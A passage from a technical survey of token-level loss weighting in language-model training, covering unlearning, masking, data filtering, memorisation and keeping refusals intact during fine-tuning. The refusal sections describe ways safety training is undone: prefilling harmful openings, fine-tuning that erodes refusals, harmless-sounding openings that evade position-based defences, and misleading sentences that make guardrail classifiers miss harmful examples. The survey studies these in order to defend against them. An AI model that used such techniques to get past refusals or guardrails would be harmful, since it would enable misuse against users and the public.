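This raised the average score on four tests of tool use and planning from 52.5 with ordinary fine-tuning to 59.3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and from 55.4 to 60.0 for Llama 3.1. Between half and two thirds of the gain came from one benchmark, Nexus. The same weighting rule scored only 49.6 and 50.2 when hand-written patterns were used to find the boilerplate, so the labels from the shuffling test mattered.

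The test detects whether a token depends on its own request. For example, an answer that calls a tool first names the tool in its reasoning and then repeats the name in the line that calls it. The repeated name is easy to copy even after shuffling, so Ye and colleagues suggest that it could count as boilerplate, although a mistake there would call the wrong tool. A fact that appeared in every answer would also pass for boilerplate.

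### Leaving facts out of pretraining

A more ambitious approach is to keep the facts out of the model from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models on Wikipedia text in which another model had marked facts such as Napoleon's date of birth. Before each fact, they inserted a database query and its result, and they masked the loss on the result so that the models learned to look facts up. The models did about as well on language-understanding tests as models trained normally on the same text, and the researchers could make a model forget TOFU authors by deleting those authors' entries from the database.

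The separation was incomplete. The table compares 382-million-parameter models on T-REx, which tests how well a model completes factual statements, and on FactScore, the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a reference source supports.

| Model | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 52.0 | 14.0 |
| Facts masked, with database | 58.1 | 31.9 |
| Facts masked, database switched off | 38.5 | 12.8 |

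Without the database, the model still reached about three quarters of the ordinary model's T-REx score. Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains in its parameters. Some of the score must also come from guessing, since an answer counts as correct on T-REx if the right word is among the first five the model writes, and the model can use general patterns to guess likely endings. It is hard to tell from the FactScore results how much knowledge remains, because the ordinary model was already so inaccurate. *Co-LMLM* (2026) continues this line of work.

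Ujváry and colleagues also found that leaving facts out did not harm language understanding. Their model averaged 39.9% on four tests, compared with 39.6% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 33.3%, however, so these tests would not reveal much damage. The scores fell when they also left out non-factual tokens.

Masking a token's loss may not remove its influence, because the token still affects how the model learns to predict later ones. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separate the two effects by giving the model one version of a text to read, $c$, and another to predict, $y$:

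$$L = \sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid c_{<i}) .$$

Researchers replaced about 10% of tokens with wrong ones, either in the text the model reads or in the text it learns to predict. Random replacements did more damage in the text to predict, and plausible ones did more damage in the text to read. Masking the loss on plausible replacements did not reduce the damage, even when the researchers knew exactly where the replacements were. Marking them as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of the damage. The replacements were errors rather than facts, but masking should have the same limit for facts. If a developer masks the loss on "Oslo" and the text continues with "the Norwegian capital", the model still trains on those words.

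### Where a fact is stored, retrieved and expressed

Research on models' internal workings suggests a deeper reason why marking tokens cannot isolate a fact. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the usual account with the name Michael Jordan. The model's weights store associations with the name and, when the model processes "Jordan", add information about the man to its internal representation of that token. Attention, which moves information between positions, later carries what is needed to the point where the model predicts the next word. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes much the same process as the standard account, though newer studies find several mechanisms whose effects add up.

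In the Lindqvist sentence, the model would therefore retrieve the birthplace while processing "Lindqvist" and express it several tokens later, when it predicts "Oslo". The fact is stored in parameters that don't belong to any token, so a loss weight on "Oslo" marks only where the fact is expressed. Moving the weight to "Lindqvist" would not help, because the loss there measures how well the model predicts the surname after "Vera".

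A forget loss on "Oslo" can still change the stored fact, since its gradient flows back through the whole computation. But the loss also falls if training only disrupts the last steps and leaves the fact in place. That may be one reason further training brings unlearned answers back so easily.

Storage is also spread out. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to process a name. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model should answer "German". They replaced the internal values at the name with values from the same sentence about Bill Gates, one stretch of layers at a time. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers.

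Across 2,000 such prompts per model, the sets averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and the layers were often not consecutive. In about 80% of cases, the search also found another set of layers that could produce the answer, usually deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues caution that the models may not use these alternatives in normal operation. If they can, unlearning that disables one set could leave the model able to produce the answer with another.

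The layers that contribute most to recalling facts also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than the feed-forward layers that earlier work had identified as the main store of facts.

### An inexact distinction that still helps

The theorem of Yüce and colleagues assumes that tokens divide cleanly into knowledge tokens and fluency tokens, but the hard cases suggest that those in ordinary text do not. A "not" carries a little information, the first piece of an occupation's name carries most of the word's information, and the category of "writer" depends on the request. A score between 0 and 1 represents this better than two groups do, but each score still applies only to a particular passage and purpose.

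Token scores can be useful even when they are inexact. Yüce and colleagues' token scores put about one in four pairs in the wrong order but still led to better unlearning than the other token-weighted methods on their main TOFU test. LaCy's parser has no information about what is true, but adding its labels to the loss improved the selection of tokens that the small model handed over.

How exact the score must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer removing passwords should mark too many tokens rather than too few, because one missed mention can leave a password recoverable. Someone fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions can miss a few facts without much harm. Knowledge and fluency should be easiest to separate for names, dates and places in short answers, and hardest for procedures, where much of the knowledge lies in the order of ordinary words.

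## Masking harmful tokens while keeping them readable

Some text is risky for a model to write but useful for it to read. A model that moderates comments has to recognise insults, and an assistant has to recognise a dangerous request in order to refuse it. Loss masking seems well suited to such text because the model still reads the masked tokens but isn't trained to produce them. However, the model also learns a good deal about those tokens, which is useful for some purposes and harmful for others.

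### What a model learns from a masked token

Suppose a developer masks "idiot" in the sentence "He called her an idiot, so the moderators deleted the comment". The hidden state of "an" (its vector inside the model) produces the prediction of "idiot", and masking drops the loss on that prediction. The hidden state of "idiot" itself, $h_s$, feeds into the predictions of later tokens, so its gradient is

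$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_s} = \sum_{t>s} w_t\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_s} .$$

The masked token's weight $w_s$ does not appear in this sum. "Deleted" is easier to predict if the hidden state of "idiot" marks the word as an insult, so training pushes the hidden state to do that. How much the model learns about the masked word depends on the text that follows it. If the developer also masks the rest of the sentence, the model can learn about the word only from later sentences, and it learns nothing from a masked span at the very end of a text.

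Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, use this effect deliberately. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), keeps the ordinary loss on low-risk tokens and replaces it on high-risk ones:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{low-risk}}\log p_t \;-\sum_{\text{high-risk}} f_t .$$

The masked variant sets $f_t = 0$. The unlikelihood variant sets $f_t = \log(1-p_t)$, which penalises the model for giving the token a high probability. The derivative of $-\log(1-p_t)$ with respect to the token's logit is $p_t$, so the downward push is strong on a likely token and weakens as the token becomes less likely. Under gradient ascent, the push instead grows as the token becomes less likely.

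| Loss on the token | Push at p = 0.90 | Push at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up, 0.10 | Up, 0.99 |
| Masked | None | None |
| Unlikelihood | Down, 0.90 | Down, 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | Down, 0.10 | Down, 0.99 |

The unlikelihood loss therefore saturates and can't fall below zero, so it avoids the two main faults of gradient ascent. But it is sensitive to wrong labels. If a classifier marks a whole sentence as toxic, the ordinary words in it count as high-risk too, and the loss penalizes most strongly the ones the model predicts best, such as "are" or "the". Masking those words by mistake only loses some training signal.

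### Recognising toxic comments

Wang and colleagues started from the second-to-last checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its pretraining data. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit discussions that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier scored each sentence, rating 34 million of the Reddit tokens as definitely toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 97 million as harmless. The masked variant excluded both toxic groups from the loss. The unlikelihood variant penalised only the definitely toxic tokens and trained normally on the possibly toxic ones, because penalising both groups had slightly harmed the model.

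The researchers measured toxic output by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and rating the continuations automatically. They measured understanding by training a linear classifier on each model's hidden states to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Both variants recognised toxicity better than a model trained normally on all the same text, and both produced significantly less toxic text. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain seems to come from exposure to toxic text rather than to Reddit text in general. The advantage remained after a round of instruction tuning.

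This is good evidence that the hidden states contain the information, but weaker evidence that the model would use it when answering. Masking also did not stop toxic output completely. When Wang and colleagues raised the amount of toxic text in steps from 20 million to 320 million tokens, the models trained with masking recognised toxicity better and also produced slightly more of it, though the increase was much smaller than with ordinary training.

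The unlikelihood variant was worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1 for the masked variant. Wrong labels could explain this, since penalising ordinary words in toxic comments should make the model worse at predicting similar harmless comments.

### Learning facts without learning names

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU's answers, without the questions, and treated the invented authors' names as high-risk. They were thinking of copyright cases, in which a developer might want a model to know about a work without reproducing it. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained an author's name and the percentages that GPT-4o judged fully or partly correct.

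| Training | Answers with a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary | 34.3 | 28.2 | 51.4 |
| Names masked | 4.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5 | 22.3 | 43.6 |

The original model often copies a name from the question. Masking almost ended this, which is surprising because it doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of names. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to produce a token is enough. A more specific explanation is that masking changes what the model learns from the remaining tokens. An answer can begin with the author's name or with "She", and the model is trained on that first word only when it is "She". Training therefore makes the pronoun more likely, partly at the expense of the name. The trained models did tend to answer with pronouns. If this is right, masking one kind of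 token makes the model more likely to produce whatever could replace it.

Suppressing the names lowered the share of fully correct answers by six to seven points. The name count also includes names harmlessly copied from the question, so it is weak evidence about whether a user could get the model to reveal a name that isn't in the question.

### Filtering medicine out of pretraining

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead tried to keep a model from acquiring a capability at all. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. Models this small have no dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for removing something like knowledge of weapons.

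They compared dropping whole documents with two ways of filtering single tokens, loss masking and what they call removal. Removal masks the loss and also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder, so later predictions can't use it. Unlike deleting the token, this keeps the rest of the sentence in position.

Filtering by token makes sense because knowledge often appears in short passages of otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which learned some French from quotations scattered through English web pages. A developer who filters whole documents has to discard a lot of good text to remove such passages.

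Rathi and Radford label medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They took an existing autoencoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had one language model describe each feature, and had another pick out the medical ones. After they dropped features with unreliable descriptions, about 600 were left. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features activate on it at least four standard deviations above their mean. The label then spreads to any neighbouring token that activates at least one medical feature, and keeps spreading until no more tokens qualify. This is how "insert" gets labelled as medical in "insert the catheter".

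Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. It combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the words after a token often determine its meaning. A linear classifier then uses their joined hidden states to classify each token. The final version had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.894 on test documents, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a larger general-purpose model.

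**The effect on medicine and biology.** At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with less than 1/7,000 of the training compute. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. The effect grew with model size. The 7,000 figure is somewhat uncertain because the training budgets in the study span only a factor of about 100, so it presumably comes from extending the unfiltered models' trend below the smallest budget.

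The token-filtered models also did poorly on medical questions, scoring around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and answering common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Their scores fell slightly on biology and not noticeably on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of text filtered from 3% to 50%. Token filtering consistently reduced biology performance less than document filtering did when both reduced medical performance by the same amount.

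### Removing a capability or recognising it

Masking and removal differed most in two of Rathi and Radford's tests. In the first, they tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared how much text this took with how much it took after RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts internal activations. In the second, they trained chat versions of the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

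| Treatment of medical text | Text needed to restore it, RMU = 1 | Refusals of health questions, compared with unfiltered model | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents dropped | 1.5 | | Nearly as many as for health questions |
| Tokens masked | 3 | Slightly fewer | No notable increase |
| Tokens removed | 13 | About twice as many | No notable increase |

The first column shows what a model still learns under masking. A model that has read "catheter" thousands of times has learned hidden states for it that help predict the surrounding words, even though it has never had to produce the word itself. An attacker can build on those hidden states. Under removal, the model has hardly seen the word and must learn it almost from scratch.

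The refusal results are harder to reconcile with SLUNG. Wang and colleagues found that models have to read toxic text to recognise it, whereas Rathi and Radford's best refusals came from the model that had read the least medical text. The likely reason, which is much the same as the one Rathi and Radford give, is that medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model without medical training can detect a health question by its unfamiliar words. This doesn't work for toxic comments, which mostly combine familiar words in hostile ways.

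Linear classifiers could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well using the filtered models' hidden states as using the unfiltered model's, and the gap shrank as models grew. But the classifiers did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another.

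Masking is a better choice than removal when the output itself is harmful, as with abuse or slurs, and the model must still judge such text when users or other models write it. If the danger is instead a capability that someone could restore by fine-tuning public weights, removal is better, because masking was over four times easier to reverse and did not improve refusals.

Even after knowledge is removed from a model, a user can supply it in the prompt. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which document filtering failed against this, and recommend combining filtering with safeguards added after pretraining. Removal is also a poor fit for dual-use knowledge that a developer wants legitimate users to have. For such knowledge, Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users.

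### How much wrong labels matter

Even the best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To test the effect of such errors, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share $r$ of its decisions, which raises the error rate to about $0.11 + 0.78r$, so flipping 5% gives about 15%. Small initial increases made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively less effect. Real mistakes are probably worse than random ones in one respect, because a classifier that always misses the same topic lets the model learn it.

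A developer can make up for a poor classifier by marking more tokens. A very low threshold marks nearly all the medical text and much of the rest, but a large enough model can learn what it needs from the unmarked tokens. In tests of masking with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering gave a better trade-off as models grew. It also made every model worse at non-medical text, so this approach takes a lot of compute.

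Exact labels mattered less for training the classifier. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse. A larger token classifier trained on a much smaller one's decisions also became better than its teacher, while a document classifier trained this way became worse. These results are encouraging for subjects where no autoencoder has suitable features. However, the classifier detects medical knowledge, so it could miss text that improves a medical capability without containing any.

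### Private values and verbatim copying

Masking can also keep a model from repeating private data, as in the experiments by Tyagi and colleagues with invented account IDs and credentials. Their method, Surprise Masking, scores a short window $W$ of tokens by their average loss under a public reference model,

$$S(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}\ell_t^{\text{ref}} ,$$

and selects the window if the score reaches a threshold. For the private values, the windows were four tokens long and overlapped, and a token lost its training loss only if all four windows containing it were selected. The method then masked every exact repeat of a selected span, because a single unmasked mention can be enough to teach the value. It worked best on the least predictable values. At one strict setting, the share of recovery credentials that the model reproduced fell from 74.7% to zero, and that of account IDs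 from 86.7% to 9.3%.

Masking the tokens flagged by OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a trained detector of personal information, preserved the model's coding ability in the same tests but did little to prevent extraction. On general text, unlike code, the detector found personal information better than surprise did. Surprise had an AUC of 0.88 for finding private values in code, 0.66 for finding personal information in general text, and 0.50, no better than guessing, for telling invented citations from real ones. False statements aren't necessarily surprising, so masking by surprise can't be expected to filter them out.

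Tyagi and colleagues stress that their method gives no formal guarantee, because a model can learn private information from the context. SLUNG exploits this effect.

An older method, the goldfish loss, does not try to find sensitive tokens at all. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, wanted to stop models from copying long passages of their training text, and simply masked about one token in $k$:

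$$w_t = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \text{hash}(x_{t-h},\dots,x_{t-1}) < 1/k\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The hash turns the preceding $h$ tokens into a fixed number between 0 and 1 that looks random, so the method masks the same tokens whenever the same passage appears, even on a different website or under a different headline. If the method chose new random tokens each time, the model would eventually learn the whole passage.

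Masked tokens interrupt verbatim copying because the model has to guess them. Suppose a model has memorised a passage so well that it gives each token a probability of 0.999. It then reproduces 256 tokens without a mistake 77% of the time. If it has to guess every third token from general knowledge, with a 0.95 probability of being right, the figure drops to about 1%. For 16 tokens, it drops only from 98% to 75%, so the model can still reproduce short phrases most of the time.

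Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss ($k = 4$). In a second experiment, when smaller models departed from the original text, they usually did so at a masked token. Benchmark scores hardly changed, though the models needed more text to reach the same validation loss. An outsider could still often tell whether a text had been in the training data.

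Later tests on larger models support the main result. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied the method to models with 70 and 405 billion parameters and reports that exact copying fell to about the level for articles the models had not been trained on. The largest model still showed a small rise, and it had probably memorised some of the masked tokens during its original pretraining. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model reproduced most test passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures, but reproduced much less of them when trained with the goldfish loss.

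The goldfish loss guards against memorizing exact wording, but not against learning facts. With $k = 4$, "Oslo" would have a three in four chance of keeping its loss, and the model would almost certainly learn a fact stated in several different ways. When Tyagi and colleagues used the goldfish loss against the extraction of private values, it helped only when it also substantially reduced coding ability, because it masks useful tokens as well as private ones.

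### A marker to read but never write

The masked token can be harmless. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) masks a label that indicates which situation the model is in. The paper addresses fine-tuning data that teaches something useful and something harmful together, such as answers in German that give dangerous financial advice. Training on such data can make a model misbehave on subjects well beyond finance.

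Before fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on invented documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special quarantine mode and behave well otherwise. A new token marks the mode. If the model wrote this marker itself, it would put itself into quarantine mode, so they masked the loss wherever the marker was the token to predict. This was meant to let the model learn to respond to the marker without learning to write it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the marker in the instructions, and tested it without the marker.

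The model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned without the preparation. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the figures were 17% and 41%. The German and the other writing styles still carried over. An otherwise identical model without the mask was clearly less safe, but O'Brien and colleagues don't know why.

Telling the model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode" also raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%, even without the marker. With a simpler method, telling the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, the model gave risky advice less often and did about as well on the broader tests. The mask therefore improved this technique, but the technique has not yet been shown to be worth using.

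### Sending the updates to separate parameters

Masking and removal both fail on the tokens that the classifier misses. Gradient routing tries to deal with these by letting the model learn the harmful material in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward pass and the loss alone and restrict only which parts of the network a token's loss can change. For an activation $a$ inside the network and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, they compute

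$$\tilde a = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{sg}(a) ,$$

where sg again stops the gradient. The value of $\tilde a$ is always $a$, but the gradient passes only where $m = 1$.

In a model with 700 million parameters, gradients from twenty tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", could pass through only 80 dimensions in the feed-forward part of each of the first eight layers. Deleting those dimensions after training raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and by 1.69 on virology. A short period of training on ordinary text reversed most of this damage. Compared with before the deletion, after the model had also retrained on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

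The virology figure was almost the same, 0.17, when the researchers left the twenty chosen tokens out of the measurement, so the deleted dimensions also held knowledge about other words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the dedicated part has learned something useful about viruses, it also helps to predict related, unmarked tokens. The errors on those tokens shrink, which weakens the training signal that would teach the rest of the network the same thing. Absorption makes routing more tolerant of missed labels than filtering, though an increase of 0.18 is modest and the method is sensitive to its settings.

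*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) extends the method, but labels whole examples instead of tokens. Examples marked as harmful update only the dedicated parameters. For clearly harmless examples, the dedicated parameters are set to zero so that the model learns to work without them. Uncertain examples update the whole network. In small models trained on English and Spanish stories, unmarked Spanish text still mostly updated the parameters reserved for Spanish, and less of what the models learned from it leaked into other parameters as model size increased.

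They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, using routing to remove its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, routing removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Routing needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning after either routing or the stricter filter, compared with 13 million after RMU.

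Routing thus appears to resist retraining about as well as strict filtering while preserving more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, though Shilov and colleagues did not compare it with token removal. Routing also has a practical advantage over both kinds of filtering, because the knowledge stays in the model until the developer deletes the dedicated parameters. In principle, a single training run could therefore produce both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

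## Keeping refusals intact while fine-tuning on new data

Before releasing a chat model, developers normally train it to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and the like. Later fine-tuning can undo this, even if the new data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers. The model's share of unsafe answers on HEx-PHI, a test with 330 harmful requests, rose from 6% to 75%.

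Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, which is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Filtering out harmful examples is not enough if harmless ones can also weaken refusals. Several methods therefore change how strongly individual tokens affect training, or penalise changes in the model's predictions of certain tokens.

### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

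Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models. They gave both models harmful requests with harmful answers and measured how much the models' predictions differed at each position. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

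Llama 2 7B Chat began its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. Such an opening can make even a base model, which has had no safety training, look safe. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. When they started the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time.

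Once an answer begins with "I cannot", a base model already predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well, so $1-p$ is small and the later tokens get little push. This may be why they change so little. Training examples also rarely show a refusal after a harmful opening, so the model doesn't learn to stop partway through a harmful answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a theorem along these lines for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to gradients that concentrate on the early tokens.

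*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request in writing before deciding whether to help. This spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment, with a peak near the decision.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

Chat models also learn fixed openings for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Many task datasets omit these openings, so the first token of their answers is unlikely under the chat model, and training strongly raises its probability. Qi and colleagues suspect that this changes how the model begins its answers in general, including its refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps and reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

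Unfamiliar openings probably explain only part of why fine-tuning weakens refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five harmless datasets, mostly with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Alpaca and Dolly, two sets of general instructions, each raised the share of harmful requests answered by a median of 22 percentage points. School mathematics problems (GSM8K) had little effect on any model except one, even though their solutions, like the answers in Alpaca and Dolly, don't begin with "Sure".

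Cao and colleagues also tested whether models with weakened refusals still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained linear classifiers on each original model's hidden states and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in every model, even one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, where the model computes the first word of its answer, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the other models. The requests that a model answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

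Fine-tuning seems to leave the model's recognition of harm in place but weaken its influence on the start of the answer. However, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. On requests from other sources, the classifiers were less accurate to begin with and also lost some of their separation at the request.

Guo and colleagues found that refusals were easy to restore, which supports the same account. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. Starting each answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 86% to 35% in one model and from 60% to 2% in another, without further training. They also tested the theory that a few unusual examples cause the unsafe answers because their gradients conflict with safety. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict still made 53% of answers unsafe, compared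 with 76% for random examples.

Guo and colleagues' evidence that the change happens in the last layers is weaker. Replacing the fine-tuned model's state after the final layer with the original model's state restored 97% of its preference for refusing. But after that layer the network only converts the state into probabilities, so the swap would restore the original prediction no matter where the change had arisen. Cao and colleagues saw models with weakened refusals diverge from models with intact refusals much earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning was also harsh, lowering the model's MMLU score from 69% to 55%. With LoRA, only 2% of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but 45% were unsafe after 5,000.

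### Limiting change by position

If refusals depend on the first few tokens, a developer can try to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model there. Qi and colleagues propose the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{start}}}\right),$$

where $p_t^{\text{start}}$ is the original model's probability for the token, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the limit at position $t$. Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by the token weight

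$$w_t = \frac{2\,(p_t^{\text{start}})^{\beta_t}}{(p_t^{\text{start}})^{\beta_t}+p_t^{\beta_t}} .$$

Here the weight falls as a token becomes more likely, unlike NPO's weight in unlearning, which falls as an answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. The table shows the weight for the strengths that Qi and colleagues chose.

| Position in the answer | β | Probability doubled | Ten times as high | 100 times as high |
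|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Later tokens | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Every weight is 1 at the start, so the first steps are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning and could break the refusals. Qi and colleagues therefore use a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat with and without each part of the method. Before fine-tuning, the figure was below 2% in every case.

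| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Warm-up only | Limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Training to obey absolutely | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Harmful answers after a trigger phrase | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

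The limit clearly helps on the harmful data, usually together with warm-up, but warm-up alone gives nearly all of the benefit on the harmless data. A developer who worries only about harmless customer data might therefore get most of the protection from warm-up, without weighting any tokens.

The limit lowered summary scores slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1 on a measure of word overlap, and lowered mathematics accuracy more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. Applying the strongest setting to all positions gave only 0.5% harmful answers after training on the harmful examples, but it also reduced mathematics accuracy to 2.1%. The weakest setting at all positions left 86.2% of answers harmful. A uniform β of 0.5 gave 7.2% harmful answers and 34.8% mathematics accuracy, both somewhat worse than the results of varying the strength by position.

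### Scoring partial answers with a guardrail model

Qi and colleagues' limit on the first five positions can fail when a harmful answer begins harmlessly. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) added a harmless-sounding opening to harmful training answers, and a model fine-tuned on them with the limit learned to produce the opening and then the harmful content.

The paper's own method, STAR-DSS, uses a guardrail model, which is a classifier that developers normally use to judge finished answers. STAR-DSS instead has it judge the answer so far, every few words. From the guardrail's logits for the labels "safe" and "unsafe", it computes a score between 0 and 1 and applies it to the latest group of tokens:

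$$s_t = \sigma(z_{\text{safe}}-z_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad L = \sum_t\left[s_t\,\ell_t + (1-s_t)\,\lambda D_t\right].$$

Here $D_t$ measures how far the model's prediction has moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The model learns as usual from text that looks safe, but the loss pulls it back towards its original prediction where the text looks unsafe. Loss masking would protect that prediction less, because updates on other tokens could still change it.

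The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. One test used only harmful fine-tuning data, and the other used a 9:1:1 mix of GSM8K, harmful examples and trusted safety examples.

| Method | Safe answers on HEx-PHI, all data harmful | Safe answers on HEx-PHI, mixed data | GSM8K accuracy, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9 | 73.9 | 35.0 |
| Limit on the first tokens | 35.8 | 44.6 | 8.0 |
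| Dropping flagged examples | 56.4 | 83.3 | 35.6 |
| STAR-DSS | 72.1 | 86.1 | 35.1 |

When all the data is harmful, a model should learn almost nothing from it, so this is a weak test of picking out individual tokens. The mixed data is a better test, and on it STAR-DSS did only slightly better than dropping whole examples that the guardrail had flagged.

The advantage is larger when the guardrail makes mistakes. Adding a misleading sentence to the end of each harmful answer made one guardrail miss 34% of harmful examples, up from 3%. When only the flagged examples were filtered out, the fine-tuned model gave safe answers to 15% of another set of harmful requests, down from 79%. STAR-DSS still gives the earlier part of such an answer a low score, because the guardrail judges that part before the misleading sentence appears.

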